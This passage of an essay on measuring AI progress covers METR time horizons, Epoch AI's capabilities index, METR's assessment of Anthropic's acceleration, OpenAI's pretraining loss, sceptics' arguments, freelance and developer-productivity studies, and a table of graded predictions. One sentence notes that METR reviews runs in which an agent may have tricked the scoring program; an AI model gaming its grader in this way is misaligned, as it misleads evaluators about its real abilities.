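| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

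The doubling time depends on the year the trend line starts. It is 196 days when measured from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. The horizon would grow by a factor of 3.6 a year at the slowest of these rates and by a factor of 17 at the fastest.

The doubling time also depends on the tasks. METR found a doubling time since 2023 of 165 days with its old set of tasks and 131 days with the new one, although none of the models had changed. Its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. So the measure is less fixed in advance than its supporters would like, though the trend clearly rises with either set of tasks.

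The measurements are weakest for long tasks. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. That is a factor of 13, or about 16 months of progress at one doubling every 131 days, so the estimate is weak evidence of whether the model was ahead of the trend. Only 31 of METR's 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those and used estimates for the rest. By May 2026 the time horizon had become saturated, like the benchmarks it was meant to outlast. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart that month, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

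METR responded in November with an update by Kinniment and colleagues that includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

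These results support the objection that METR's older tasks are unrepresentative. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* makes this objection to METR's chart, which has been unusually influential. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, called the chart the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI. METR accepts much of the criticism. Its tasks have clear instructions and are scored by a program, and it found that agents do worse on messier work. It also compares agents with people who, like new hires, don't know the project. An employee who does would often need much less time.

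But an unrepresentative set of tasks can exaggerate how capable AI is without exaggerating how fast it improves. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, although the horizons were very different. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* also found rapid improvement in real work. In March 2026 the company's agents completed an estimated 23 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. In October they completed 46 percent of such tasks, and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight hours. Because they did better on the longer tasks in October than on tasks half as long in March, their horizon at a 23 percent success rate more than doubled in seven months.

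The horizon measured at OpenAI was far shorter than METR's. A 46 percent success rate on tasks of two to four hours implies a 50 percent horizon of less than four hours, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours on METR's tasks eight months earlier. Naam also objects that, at 80 percent success, the horizon inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. OpenAI's figures confirm rapid improvement in real research, but they don't support treating METR's horizon as the length of job that a company can hand over to AI.

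### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Epoch AI's capabilities index combines results from 41 benchmarks, including some that have since become saturated, into a single scale, without needing data on how long tasks take humans. Suppose an old model took tests A and B, and a new one took tests B and C. The old model's scores show how much harder B is than A, and the new model's scores show how much harder C is than B. All three tests can then be placed on the same scale, even though neither model took both A and C, and the two models can be compared across all of them.

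Epoch AI compares this to chess, where both players and puzzles can have an Elo rating. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, which describes how quickly scores rise as models improve. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model scores 50 percent on a test when its capability equals the test's difficulty. Epoch AI finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the scores. It borrowed this approach from educational testing, where examiners use it to compare students who sat different exams.

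Suppose a test has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, and the best model gains exactly 14 points every year. The model starts at 136 and scores 20 percent. A year later it reaches 150 and scores 50 percent, and in the next three years it scores 80, 94 and 98.5 percent. Someone who watched only this test would think progress had nearly stopped in the last year, although the pace never changed. *A benchmark is a sensor* makes the general point that a test registers improvement well only near its own difficulty. A test with questions of many difficulties works over a wider range, but it has fewer questions at each level, so its results are noisier.

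Under the same formula, a rise from 2 percent to 4 percent can be about as large a step as one from 10 to 20. A score of 2 percent means one success for every 49 failures, and 4 percent means one for every 24, so the odds of success roughly double. Going from 10 percent to 20 changes the odds from one to nine to one to four, which is slightly more than double. On the invented test, the rise from 2 to 4 percent takes 7 index points, or about six months of progress, and the rise from 10 to 20 takes 8, or about seven months. A rise from 50 to 52 percent takes less than one point.

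| Change in score | Change in the odds | Index points on the invented test |
|---|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | 1:49 to 1:24 | 7.1 |
| 10% to 20% | 1:9 to 1:4 | 8.1 |
| 50% to 52% | 1:1 to 13:12 | 0.8 |
| 96% to 98% | 24:1 to 49:1 | 7.1 |

Very low scores are also the easiest to misread. On a test of 100 questions, going from 2 percent to 4 means two more correct answers, which could easily be luck. Going from 10 percent to 20 means ten more, which is much harder to explain by chance. A newspaper report that a model has "doubled its score" may therefore describe half a year of progress or no progress, depending on how many questions there were.

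The index has arbitrary units and no maximum. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Gaps between scores can be compared with each other, but a model with 165 points can't be called 10 percent better than one with 150. That 15-point gap amounts to slightly more than a year of progress at the rate since September 2024, which is about 14 points a year.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro came out in November 2025, three months after GPT-5, and scores 154.0 in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Its 4-point gain over GPT-5 is close to what the trend would predict for that period. But the interval around the score runs from 151.5 to 158.4, so the true gain could have been less than half or twice as large. Comparing two successive models therefore gives only weak evidence of pace.

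Training on test material could inflate these figures. An index of 41 benchmarks offers some protection, because memorising the answers to one of them raises a model's overall score only a little. METR keeps some of its tasks private and has people review runs in which an agent may have tricked the scoring program. Contamination also makes a trend too steep only if it gets worse over time, since adding the same few points to every model's score would raise the line without changing its slope. But the index cannot rule out that companies increasingly train their models for the kinds of task that benchmarks contain, which would make scores rise faster than untested abilities.

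A single score also hides how much a model's ability varies between fields. A model that is excellent in one field and poor in others gets a low score, which is reasonable for a measure of general capability but unhelpful to someone who works in that field.

### The change of trend in 2024

The pace of a steady trend can change, as it did in 2024. Epoch AI found that the best score on the index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, and estimated that growth sped up by 90 percent in April 2024. METR's time horizon showed a smaller acceleration, of 40 percent, in October of that year.

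Epoch AI links the change to reasoning models and to reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model tries tasks and learns from whether it succeeds. The timing fits only roughly, because OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, five months after the estimated April date. But the chart has few record-setting models, so the estimate can easily be off by that much, and Epoch AI's current figures date the faster trend from September.

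Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* compares four measures and finds no acceleration on one of them, WeirdML V2, where a single straight line fits the results best. WeirdML V2 tests models on unusual machine-learning problems, giving them five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that companies have not used reinforcement learning to train models for these conditions. If that is right, the 2024 speed-up was real but greatest on the kinds of task that the new training covered, and an index made up mostly of such tasks would show more acceleration than a broader one.

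The results from before 2024 didn't show that the slope was about to change. People who relied on the longer trend in time horizons had the same problem. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* explains that extending the trend from 2019 to 2025 gave a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours for the end of 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours in February. A trend shows how fast AI has been improving, but it can predict the future pace only if whatever drives it stays the same.

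### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence that progress sped up again is METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace has doubled, though it covers only well-specified tasks at one company. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR reached this estimate by working with the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index. Since October 2025 its scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR's comparison, in which Anthropic made as much progress in the past year as in the two years before that.

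This result depends heavily on unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three, which METR knew as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4 and which Anthropic finished training between July and October. These newer models make it harder to believe that Anthropic made a single jump with Mythos, a family of models above its Opus line, and then continued at the old pace. Mowshowitz concedes that one could argue this from public models alone.

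METR is confident that the amount of computation used to train models did not start growing faster. It attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its research, but stresses that this figure is very uncertain. Employees gave much higher estimates of their own gains, saying in informal polls on the company's messaging system that the latest model made them up to 12 times as productive. METR treats this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because a company does not speed up as much as its individual employees do. A programmer who writes code ten times as fast may still have to wait a week for an experiment to finish.

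Readers can check very little of this. Mowshowitz reports that METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had seen data on algorithmic efficiency, the strength of models at each stage of training, computing budgets and how much progress came from particular employees. It had also interviewed about 15 staff. Anthropic's redactions include the analysis of possible bottlenecks to progress. METR had agreed to this arrangement in return for access, and could state only what kind of data it had seen and whether its conclusions depended on anything removed.

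Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but argues that the details are commercially sensitive and that other companies could use them to go faster. He may well be right, but the redactions also remove one of the main advantages of a trend over an impression, because outsiders must now trust METR's judgement as they once had to trust Gates's. METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free access to their models. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, and investors tend to like fast progress.

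METR gives two reasons its estimate could be too high. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, where AI improves fastest. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, develops this second doubt into a different explanation. The acceleration of 2024 came almost entirely from OpenAI, whose models overtook everyone else's. The growth of Anthropic's models also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. Each company therefore sped up once, and both may have done so because of large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic adopted later. Nobody credited AI assistants with OpenAI's speed-up, because the assistants of 2024 were not good enough. The later change also appears in Epoch AI's ordinary index, so it is not just a product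 of Anthropic's own tests.

The growth rate of a total can rise in this way even when the growth rates of its parts don't. Benjamin Todd gives an example from revenue in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* OpenAI's revenue had been growing by a factor of three to four each year, and Anthropic's by a factor of ten. As Anthropic's share of the total increased, the combined growth rate rose from 3.2 times in 2024 to 8 times in 2026, even if neither company was growing faster.

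Another commentator, dprkay (2026), redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump when Mythos arrived, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier pace, fits the results quite well. A single jump and a lasting increase in pace lead to different forecasts. If a company that usually gains 15 points a year also makes a single jump of 14, it gains 29 that year, the same as if its pace had almost doubled. The next year, it gains 15 points if it only jumped and 29 if its pace increased. The two are difficult to tell apart with only a year of results.

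METR's account is closer to these critics' view than the headlines suggest. It thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, and credits AI with most of the acceleration only as of October 2026. More data should help settle the matter. Anthropic's models should now improve at a steady, higher rate if the company merely adopted reinforcement learning late, but at a rate that keeps rising if AI is doing more and more of the research. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the rate from rising in the next twelve months, but it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the assessment and was not confident in that conclusion.

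### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict the next piece of a text. The loss measures how bad its predictions are. *OpenAI's Perplexity and Intelligence*, by Pachocki, reports the loss as log-perplexity, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the piece that came next. On a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99, GPT-4 had 0.91, and the model that began to solve major open problems in mathematics had about 0.76. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct next piece rose from 37 percent to 40 and then to 47.

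Pachocki argues that this measure has remained useful while ordinary benchmarks have come and gone. The same test works for GPT-2 and today's models, and no one has to decide which abilities are important. But it doesn't show which new abilities will appear. Nobody knew in advance that a log-perplexity of 0.76 would be enough for a model to resolve famous conjectures.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed OpenAI's figures for METR by fitting two straight lines to the results for 13 models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown, because each further reduction in loss normally takes a larger increase in computing power than the last.

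Progress was uneven during the slow period. The drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was 0.08, about as much as the fitted line falls in all the years before 2026. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. OpenAI's pretraining improved a great deal, stalled, and then improved a great deal again.

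This pattern suggests an ordinary explanation for the acceleration. The commentator gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If the company solved its problems and then applied everything it had learned in the meantime, the loss would fall abruptly even if research had never sped up. OpenAI similarly attributes the change mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and a smaller part to automation, although AI has already made meaningful contributions to the design of its most recent models.

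The measurement may also exaggerate the contrast. Models read text in chunks called tokens, and OpenAI introduced a new way of dividing text with GPT-4o in 2024. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so if the figures do not correct for the change, they understate the progress between GPT-4 and its successors. The earlier line would then be too flat and the factor of seven too large. But a change in 2024 cannot explain a sharp fall that began in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of code is small.

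The loss also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) presents a loss curve for Anthropic's models, which also falls over time, and stresses that the curve does not depend on reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. At 14 points a year, that gap equals about 19 months of progress, and much of it came from reinforcement learning.

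The two measures therefore diverged from 2023 to 2025. Pretraining at OpenAI hardly improved, while the best score on Epoch AI's index began to rise twice as fast. When Gates said in October 2023 that GPT technology had reached a plateau, he was largely right about pretraining, which the loss measures, but wrong about what the models would be able to do, because their developers had found another way to improve them.

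## The view that demonstrations and test scores overstate progress

Sceptics rarely deny the upward trends in these charts, but they have argued since the 1960s that people read too much into test results and demonstrations. They say observers credit a machine with abilities it lacks and take an early success as a sign that the rest will follow.

### ELIZA and the first step

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist. It searched the user's sentence for keywords and rearranged the words around them. If someone typed "It seems that you hate me", it could reply "What makes you think I hate you?" without any representation of what hatred is. Weizenbaum recalled in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason* that his secretary had watched him work on the program for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked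 him to leave the room.

The tendency to treat a program as if it had human abilities is known as the ELIZA effect. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* quotes the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who calls language models "deeply flawed imitators" that prey on it. Language models are harder to check than ELIZA, however. Weizenbaum could show that ELIZA understood nothing by printing its rules. Nobody can tell what a language model can do by reading the billions of numbers inside it, so further tests are the only way to find out how much of its apparent ability is real.

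The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was more worried about extrapolation. In *A History of First Step Fallacies*, Dreyfus (2012) described the first-step fallacy, a name he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. The fallacy is to treat limited early success as evidence that a project will eventually succeed. Similarly, someone who climbs a hill gets closer to the sky but will not reach it by continuing to climb.

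In *The AI Illusion*, Pieraccini (2026) recalls that in the 1990s he and his colleagues in speech recognition kept promising natural conversation with machines within a few years. Bill Gates was perhaps the most persistent. Between 1997 and 2005 he predicted that speech recognition would become mainstream by 2002, 2003, 2007, 2008, 2010 or 2015. Meeting those expectations took nearly thirty more years and a completely different technology.

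But people do now talk to machines, so the researchers were right that it was possible, though wrong about the date and the method. The first-step fallacy is a reason not to infer much from one success, but it gives no reason to think a goal is out of reach.

### What passing an exam implies

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who ran MIT's AI laboratory until 2007, argues that observers overestimate machines because they assume a machine that performs a task has the broader competence a person would have. In his 2017 essay on the "seven deadly sins" of predicting AI, he imagines a person who tells us that a photograph shows people playing frisbee in a park. We naturally assume that this person knows what shape a frisbee is and roughly how far someone can throw one. The software of the time could produce the caption but could not answer those questions. Brooks had already named the error in *Mistaking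 Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (2015), and he writes on his blog that the resulting estimates are usually wildly inflated.

By this argument, a student who earns a 5 on Gates's biology exam can usually also plan a simple experiment and notice when a result makes no sense, because people tend to learn these skills together. A machine may answer the exam questions without having the other skills, in which case an observer who judges it as if it were a student will expect too much of it.

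Hardly anyone disputes the claim about students. Researchers can test the claim about the machine by giving it the related tasks. They can also test whether observers expect too much by asking them to predict the results beforehand.

In *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute and Martha Lewis tested related skills by altering letter puzzles that GPT-3 had solved about as well as people. In one such puzzle, abc changes to abd, and the solver has to change ijk in the same way. Mitchell and Lewis shuffled the alphabet, showed the new order and set similar puzzles. People still did well, but the GPT models did much worse. The researchers who reported the original result replied that GPT-4 could solve the altered puzzles if it was allowed to run code to work out the letters' positions,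 so its weakness may have been in counting rather than analogy. Either way, its score on the ordinary puzzles had hidden a weakness that people who solve them don't usually have.

Sceptics argue that an AI system's success at a hard task is weak evidence that it can do easier ones. They less often mention that, for the same reason, failure at an easy task is weak evidence that it can't do harder ones. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, begins with a "ridiculous" mistake by an AI system. A person who made mistakes like that probably couldn't prove a hard theorem, but a language model can make them and still prove one.

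### What LeCun and Marcus believe now

LeCun said in January 2023 that ChatGPT was "nothing revolutionary", although the public saw it as revolutionary. Futurism's *It's nothing revolutionary* reports that he was talking about its "underlying techniques". Popular Science's *Is ChatGPT groundbreaking?* reports that he said this because Google, Meta and half a dozen start-ups had very similar models. He was right about the techniques, since Google researchers had published the basic design of such models in 2017. But Gates was judging what the model could do, and a technology is no less important because several companies have it.

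LeCun has since left Meta and founded AMI Labs, which develops "world models", systems meant to predict events in their physical surroundings. He told an audience in Paris in September that language models are very limited and not a viable path to human-like intelligence, as Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026) reports. In Seoul in October he acknowledged that they do very well at programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, according to 凤凰网's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). He said most of the real world is much harder to predict than language. No company has built a robot that can do a task without any training, or a car that can drive itself everywhere, whereas a teenager learns to drive in a few hours.

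Xataka's *El gran baño de realidad de Yann LeCun* points out that a four-year-old has already taken in more raw data through sight and touch than the largest model has from text. This supports LeCun's view that text leaves out a lot, but it also means that a teenager's few hours of driving practice come after many years of learning about the physical world. LeCun also has a commercial interest in the question, because his company is betting on a different approach.

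Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls the Riemann proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but doubts that the methods will work as well elsewhere. Alpöge guided the work, and he and Claude relied on Lean and on a library of over two million lines of computer-checked mathematics. Medicine and business have nothing similar. Marcus compares the proof to the 1997 victory of IBM's Deep Blue over the chess champion Garry Kasparov, which led to little outside chess.

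Marcus (2026) was more uncertain about OpenAI's October results. In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, he wrote that the system could be a real step towards AGI or could have no generality at all, and objected that outsiders knew nothing about its failure rate, which is now known to be about 90 percent.

If Marcus's comparison with Deep Blue is right, today's models should improve quickly where a program can check the answer and slowly everywhere else. Freelance work is a good test of this because much of it can't be checked by a program.

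### Real freelance projects

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of 240 projects from work they bought from freelancers. Each project includes the brief, any files needed for the job, and the freelancer's finished work. The projects cover 23 kinds of work, including architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. Half took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200. The team keeps 230 projects private so that companies cannot train models on them.

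An AI agent receives the brief and the files and submits its own version. Three people then compare the agent's version with the freelancer's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The agent's score is the percentage of projects on which a majority judges that the client would.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5 percent. It mostly succeeded on cheap projects, which made up 1.2 percent of the total value. Many failures were basic. About 18 percent of the agents' submissions had corrupted files, and 36 percent were incomplete, for example an eight-second video when the client asked for eight minutes.

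These results strongly support the sceptics' argument. GPT-5 had a time horizon of 3 hours 34 minutes on METR's tasks. If METR's curve with β equal to 1 applied to freelance work, GPT-5 would complete about 24 percent of projects that take a person 11.5 hours, but it completed 1.7 percent of the whole collection. Much of the difference comes from the kind of work, since METR's tasks are mostly in software while many freelance projects require checking images, sound or video. But sceptics say a high score can't guarantee related skills like these.

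Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reported a score of 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21 percent each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The best agent's success rate had risen from one project in forty to about two in five. Such a large rise is hard to reconcile with the Deep Blue comparison, because no proof checker can tell whether a client would accept a logo or a floor plan. Sceptics were right about what agents could do in 2025, but it was a mistake to take the low score as a sign of slow progress.

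Even a perfect score would not mean that AI could do all remote work, because the benchmark leaves out jobs that involve talking to a client or working in a team, such as tutoring and project management. Reviewers also spent an average of only 11 minutes on each submission, which is enough to notice a corrupted file but perhaps not a subtle mistake in an engineering drawing. Such mistakes matter more as the work improves. On the other hand, the standard for AI is high, because every project comes from a freelancer who finished the job. A freelancer chosen at random would not score 100 percent either.

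### Programmers with and without AI

Benchmarks measure what AI can do alone, but most people use it as an assistant. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial for METR that tested whether AI made programmers faster. The 16 developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took two hours on average, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. Each task was then randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

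The trial measured the change in average time:

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

In the trial, developers took 19 percent longer to complete tasks with AI, with an interval from 2 to 39 percent, so a task that took 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it. The developers had expected it to take 76 minutes with AI, and even after the trial they thought AI had cut the time to 80. Economists who read a description of the experiment predicted 61 minutes, and machine-learning experts predicted 62.

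This is good evidence that observers overestimate AI, because their predictions were on record before the result. It also shows that using a tool does not necessarily correct the error. But the setting was difficult for AI, because the developers knew their code extremely well and their projects had very high standards. Becker and colleagues stress that the result does not rule out AI being useful elsewhere, or later models speeding up the same people.

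Other trials found gains. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) summarises two experiments. In the first, programmers with an AI assistant finished a task 55.8 percent faster. In the second, 4,867 developers at several large companies became 26 percent more productive on average, with most of the gain going to junior developers. Both figures are hard to compare with METR's. Becker and colleagues point out that the task in the first experiment was to write a very simple web server, and models had probably seen many examples of this. Studies in companies often count code changes, and a developer can increase that count by splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

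METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial took 18 percent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The 47 new developers took 4 percent less time, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more, so neither group's result rules out zero effect.

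METR doesn't trust these figures, because AI had become too popular for the experiment to work well. Some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to give up AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take him twenty. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI would have saved the most time, so the true gain is probably larger.

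Surveys give much higher figures, but the first trial is a reason to distrust them. In a survey that METR published in May 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents also estimated that in March 2025, when participants in the first trial were working more slowly with AI, it had made their own work 1.3 times as valuable. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the trial's result.

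Speeding up individual developers does not always speed up their team. *Vibe Coding* (2026) cites data from 22,000 developers up to May 2026. Individual gains had persisted, but code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster. Extra work for colleagues therefore offsets some of the time that AI saves. The slowdown of early 2025 has probably disappeared, but nobody has reliably measured the current gain.

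### Whether sceptics move the standard

The usual charge against sceptics is that they name something AI cannot do, then name something else when AI does it. The Riemann hypothesis is a natural test of this charge. In Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, the AI safety advocate Eliezer Yudkowsky says it was the mathematical result that people had most clearly named in advance as a warning of dangerously advanced AI. When the proof came, Marcus stressed the human guidance. According to The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, the mathematician Eugenia Cheng wrote that the proof was not mathematics at all, and compared it to inventing a helicopter that flies to the top of Everest and calling that mountaineering.

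Neither Marcus nor Cheng is clearly moving the standard, because that would require having accepted the old one. Marcus says he predicted in 2024 that methods based on checking answers would help mathematics more than other fields. Cheng's objection is about what mathematics is for, and a proof that nobody understands would not answer it. Sceptics are also a large group, so when one sceptic's objection fails and another sceptic raises a new one, the whole group can seem to have changed its mind.

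It is fairer to look at the limits that particular people have stated. Dreyfus stated one of the oldest in 1967, arguing that a computer-controlled arm could not reasonably be expected to move fast enough to play ping-pong. Papert mocked this claim in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), and by the 1980s engineers had built a robot that could play. The table compares Dreyfus's limit with later ones.

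| Stated limit | Who stated it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A computer-controlled arm is too slow for ping-pong | Dreyfus, 1967 | Passed |
| A model trained only on text will never learn that an object on a table moves when you push the table | LeCun, 2022 | Passed |
| AI will not turn ordinary written proofs into a form that computers can check | Marcus, 2022 | Passed, even for a proof of 15,000 pages |
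| Language models retrieve information but do not invent new solutions | LeCun | Passed in mathematics |
| No robot does new tasks without training, and no car drives itself everywhere | LeCun, 2026 | Remains |
| Deep learning is "hitting a wall" | Marcus, 2022 | Too vague to check |
| Language models will never be completely reliable | Marcus | Too vague to check |
| Language models are not a path to human-like intelligence | LeCun, 2026 | Too vague to check |

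The clearest statements of this view have mostly turned out to be wrong, and some people have admitted it. A mathematician writes in *When machines do math* (The Indian Express) that three years ago he assumed language models could not do original mathematics, and that this "has not aged well". Others have been less willing to accept the evidence. Singal reports in *The Strange, Dark Tale* that some AI sceptics with large followings spread a physics student's claim to have found a fatal flaw in the Riemann proof. The student kept making the claim after the experts who maintain Lean had confirmed that the proof was correct.

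Marcus's "wall" is harder to judge. Infobae's *"La gran mentira" de la IA* (2026) explains that his 2022 essay called for combining neural networks with conventional, rule-based programming. He now says that companies have quietly done this since late 2023 by surrounding their models with ordinary code. Some evidence for this comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, whose code the company accidentally published in March. Researchers estimated that 98.4 percent of its more than 500,000 lines were infrastructure around a simple loop in which the model outputs a request and the program carries it out.

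Marcus had already recommended the combination in the same essay, so he did not invent this explanation after the fact. But the number of lines of code doesn't show which part provides the ability. OpenAI's pretraining loss, which measures a model without any surrounding code, has fallen sharply this year, so the models themselves have improved too. Marcus never said how much conventional code a system needs before its success counts in favour of his view, so his view is compatible with almost any progress.

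Marcus's claim about reliability has a similar problem. Stephan reports in *„Investoren werden sehr viel Geld verlieren“* that Marcus has argued for more than a decade that language models will never be completely reliable. One mistake in a million answers would prove him right but would not matter to most users. No human professional is completely reliable either. The claim would be useful if it specified a task and an error rate, for example that no model will prepare company tax returns with fewer serious errors than an accountant. In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026), Marcus admits he was wrong about how long investors would stay enthusiastic, but stands by his warnings about reliability.

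People who think AGI has arrived also move the standard, but in the other direction. Quattrociocchi and colleagues complain that "AGI" used to mean flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, but some people now use it to mean high benchmark scores or the ability to do much of the work that people are paid for. In an extreme example from R&D World, Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia said AGI had already been achieved, but he meant an AI agent that could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He said there was zero chance that 100,000 such agents could build a company like Nvidia.

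## What prominent technologists have predicted, and how the predictions compare

Huang's claim that AGI has arrived depends on his own unusual definition, so it can't be checked against other people's forecasts. Most public predictions about AI lack a clear claim, a deadline or a way to tell whether they came true. Graders then have to supply the missing details, and their choices can determine whether a prediction counts as correct.

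### Predictions that have come due

Two collections quote and grade well-known predictions. *2025 in AI predictions*, an annual roundup on the forum LessWrong, grades predictions about 2025 and lists newer ones with deadlines as late as 2050. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) covers 11 prominent forecasts and uses two AI models to check the verdicts. The table draws mostly on these two collections, but its last column reflects events up to December 2026.

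| Who and when | Claim | How to tell | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | Deep learning will "do better than radiologists", so stop training them | Not specified | 2021 | Missed, judged by the number of radiologists |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a bet with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano | An AI will win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | The contest's gold-medal score | 2025 | Correct: a Google DeepMind model scored 35 out of 42 |
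| Elon Musk, 2024 | AI will "probably be smarter than any single human" | Not specified | End of 2025 | Missed on most readings |
| Sam Altman, January 2025 | The first AI agents may "join the workforce" | A material change in companies' output | End of 2025 | Missed, according to the Ledger |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI will be writing 90 percent of code | Not specified whose code, or how to count it | September 2025 | Missed on most readings |
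| Gary Marcus, 2025 | No single system will do more than four of the tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage | A list of ten tasks | End of 2025 | Correct |
| Julian Schrittwieser, 2025 | Models will work autonomously for full days | Eight working hours | Mid-2026 | Correct at 50 percent success on METR's tasks |
| Eric Schmidt, July 2025 | "World-class mathematicians" that are AI | Not specified | July 2026 | Correct on most readings |
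| Eric Schmidt, July 2025 | "World-class programmers" that are AI | Not specified | July 2027 | Open |
| Elon Musk, 2025 | Digital superintelligence | "Smarter than any human at anything" | End of 2026 | Not reached, with less than four weeks left |
| Gary Marcus, 2025 | Home robots will be "all demo and very little product" | Not specified | End of 2026 | Open |

Hinton, one of the inventors of modern neural networks, claimed that software would do the job better than radiologists and that hospitals would stop needing them. AI Forecast Ledger grades him on the number of radiologists in the United States, which rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. That headcount tests the claim about hospitals, which concerns AI's significance, but it can't test the claim about software's ability, which is the one Hinton called completely obvious. His advice against training in radiology was bad in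 any case, because the profession now has a shortage.

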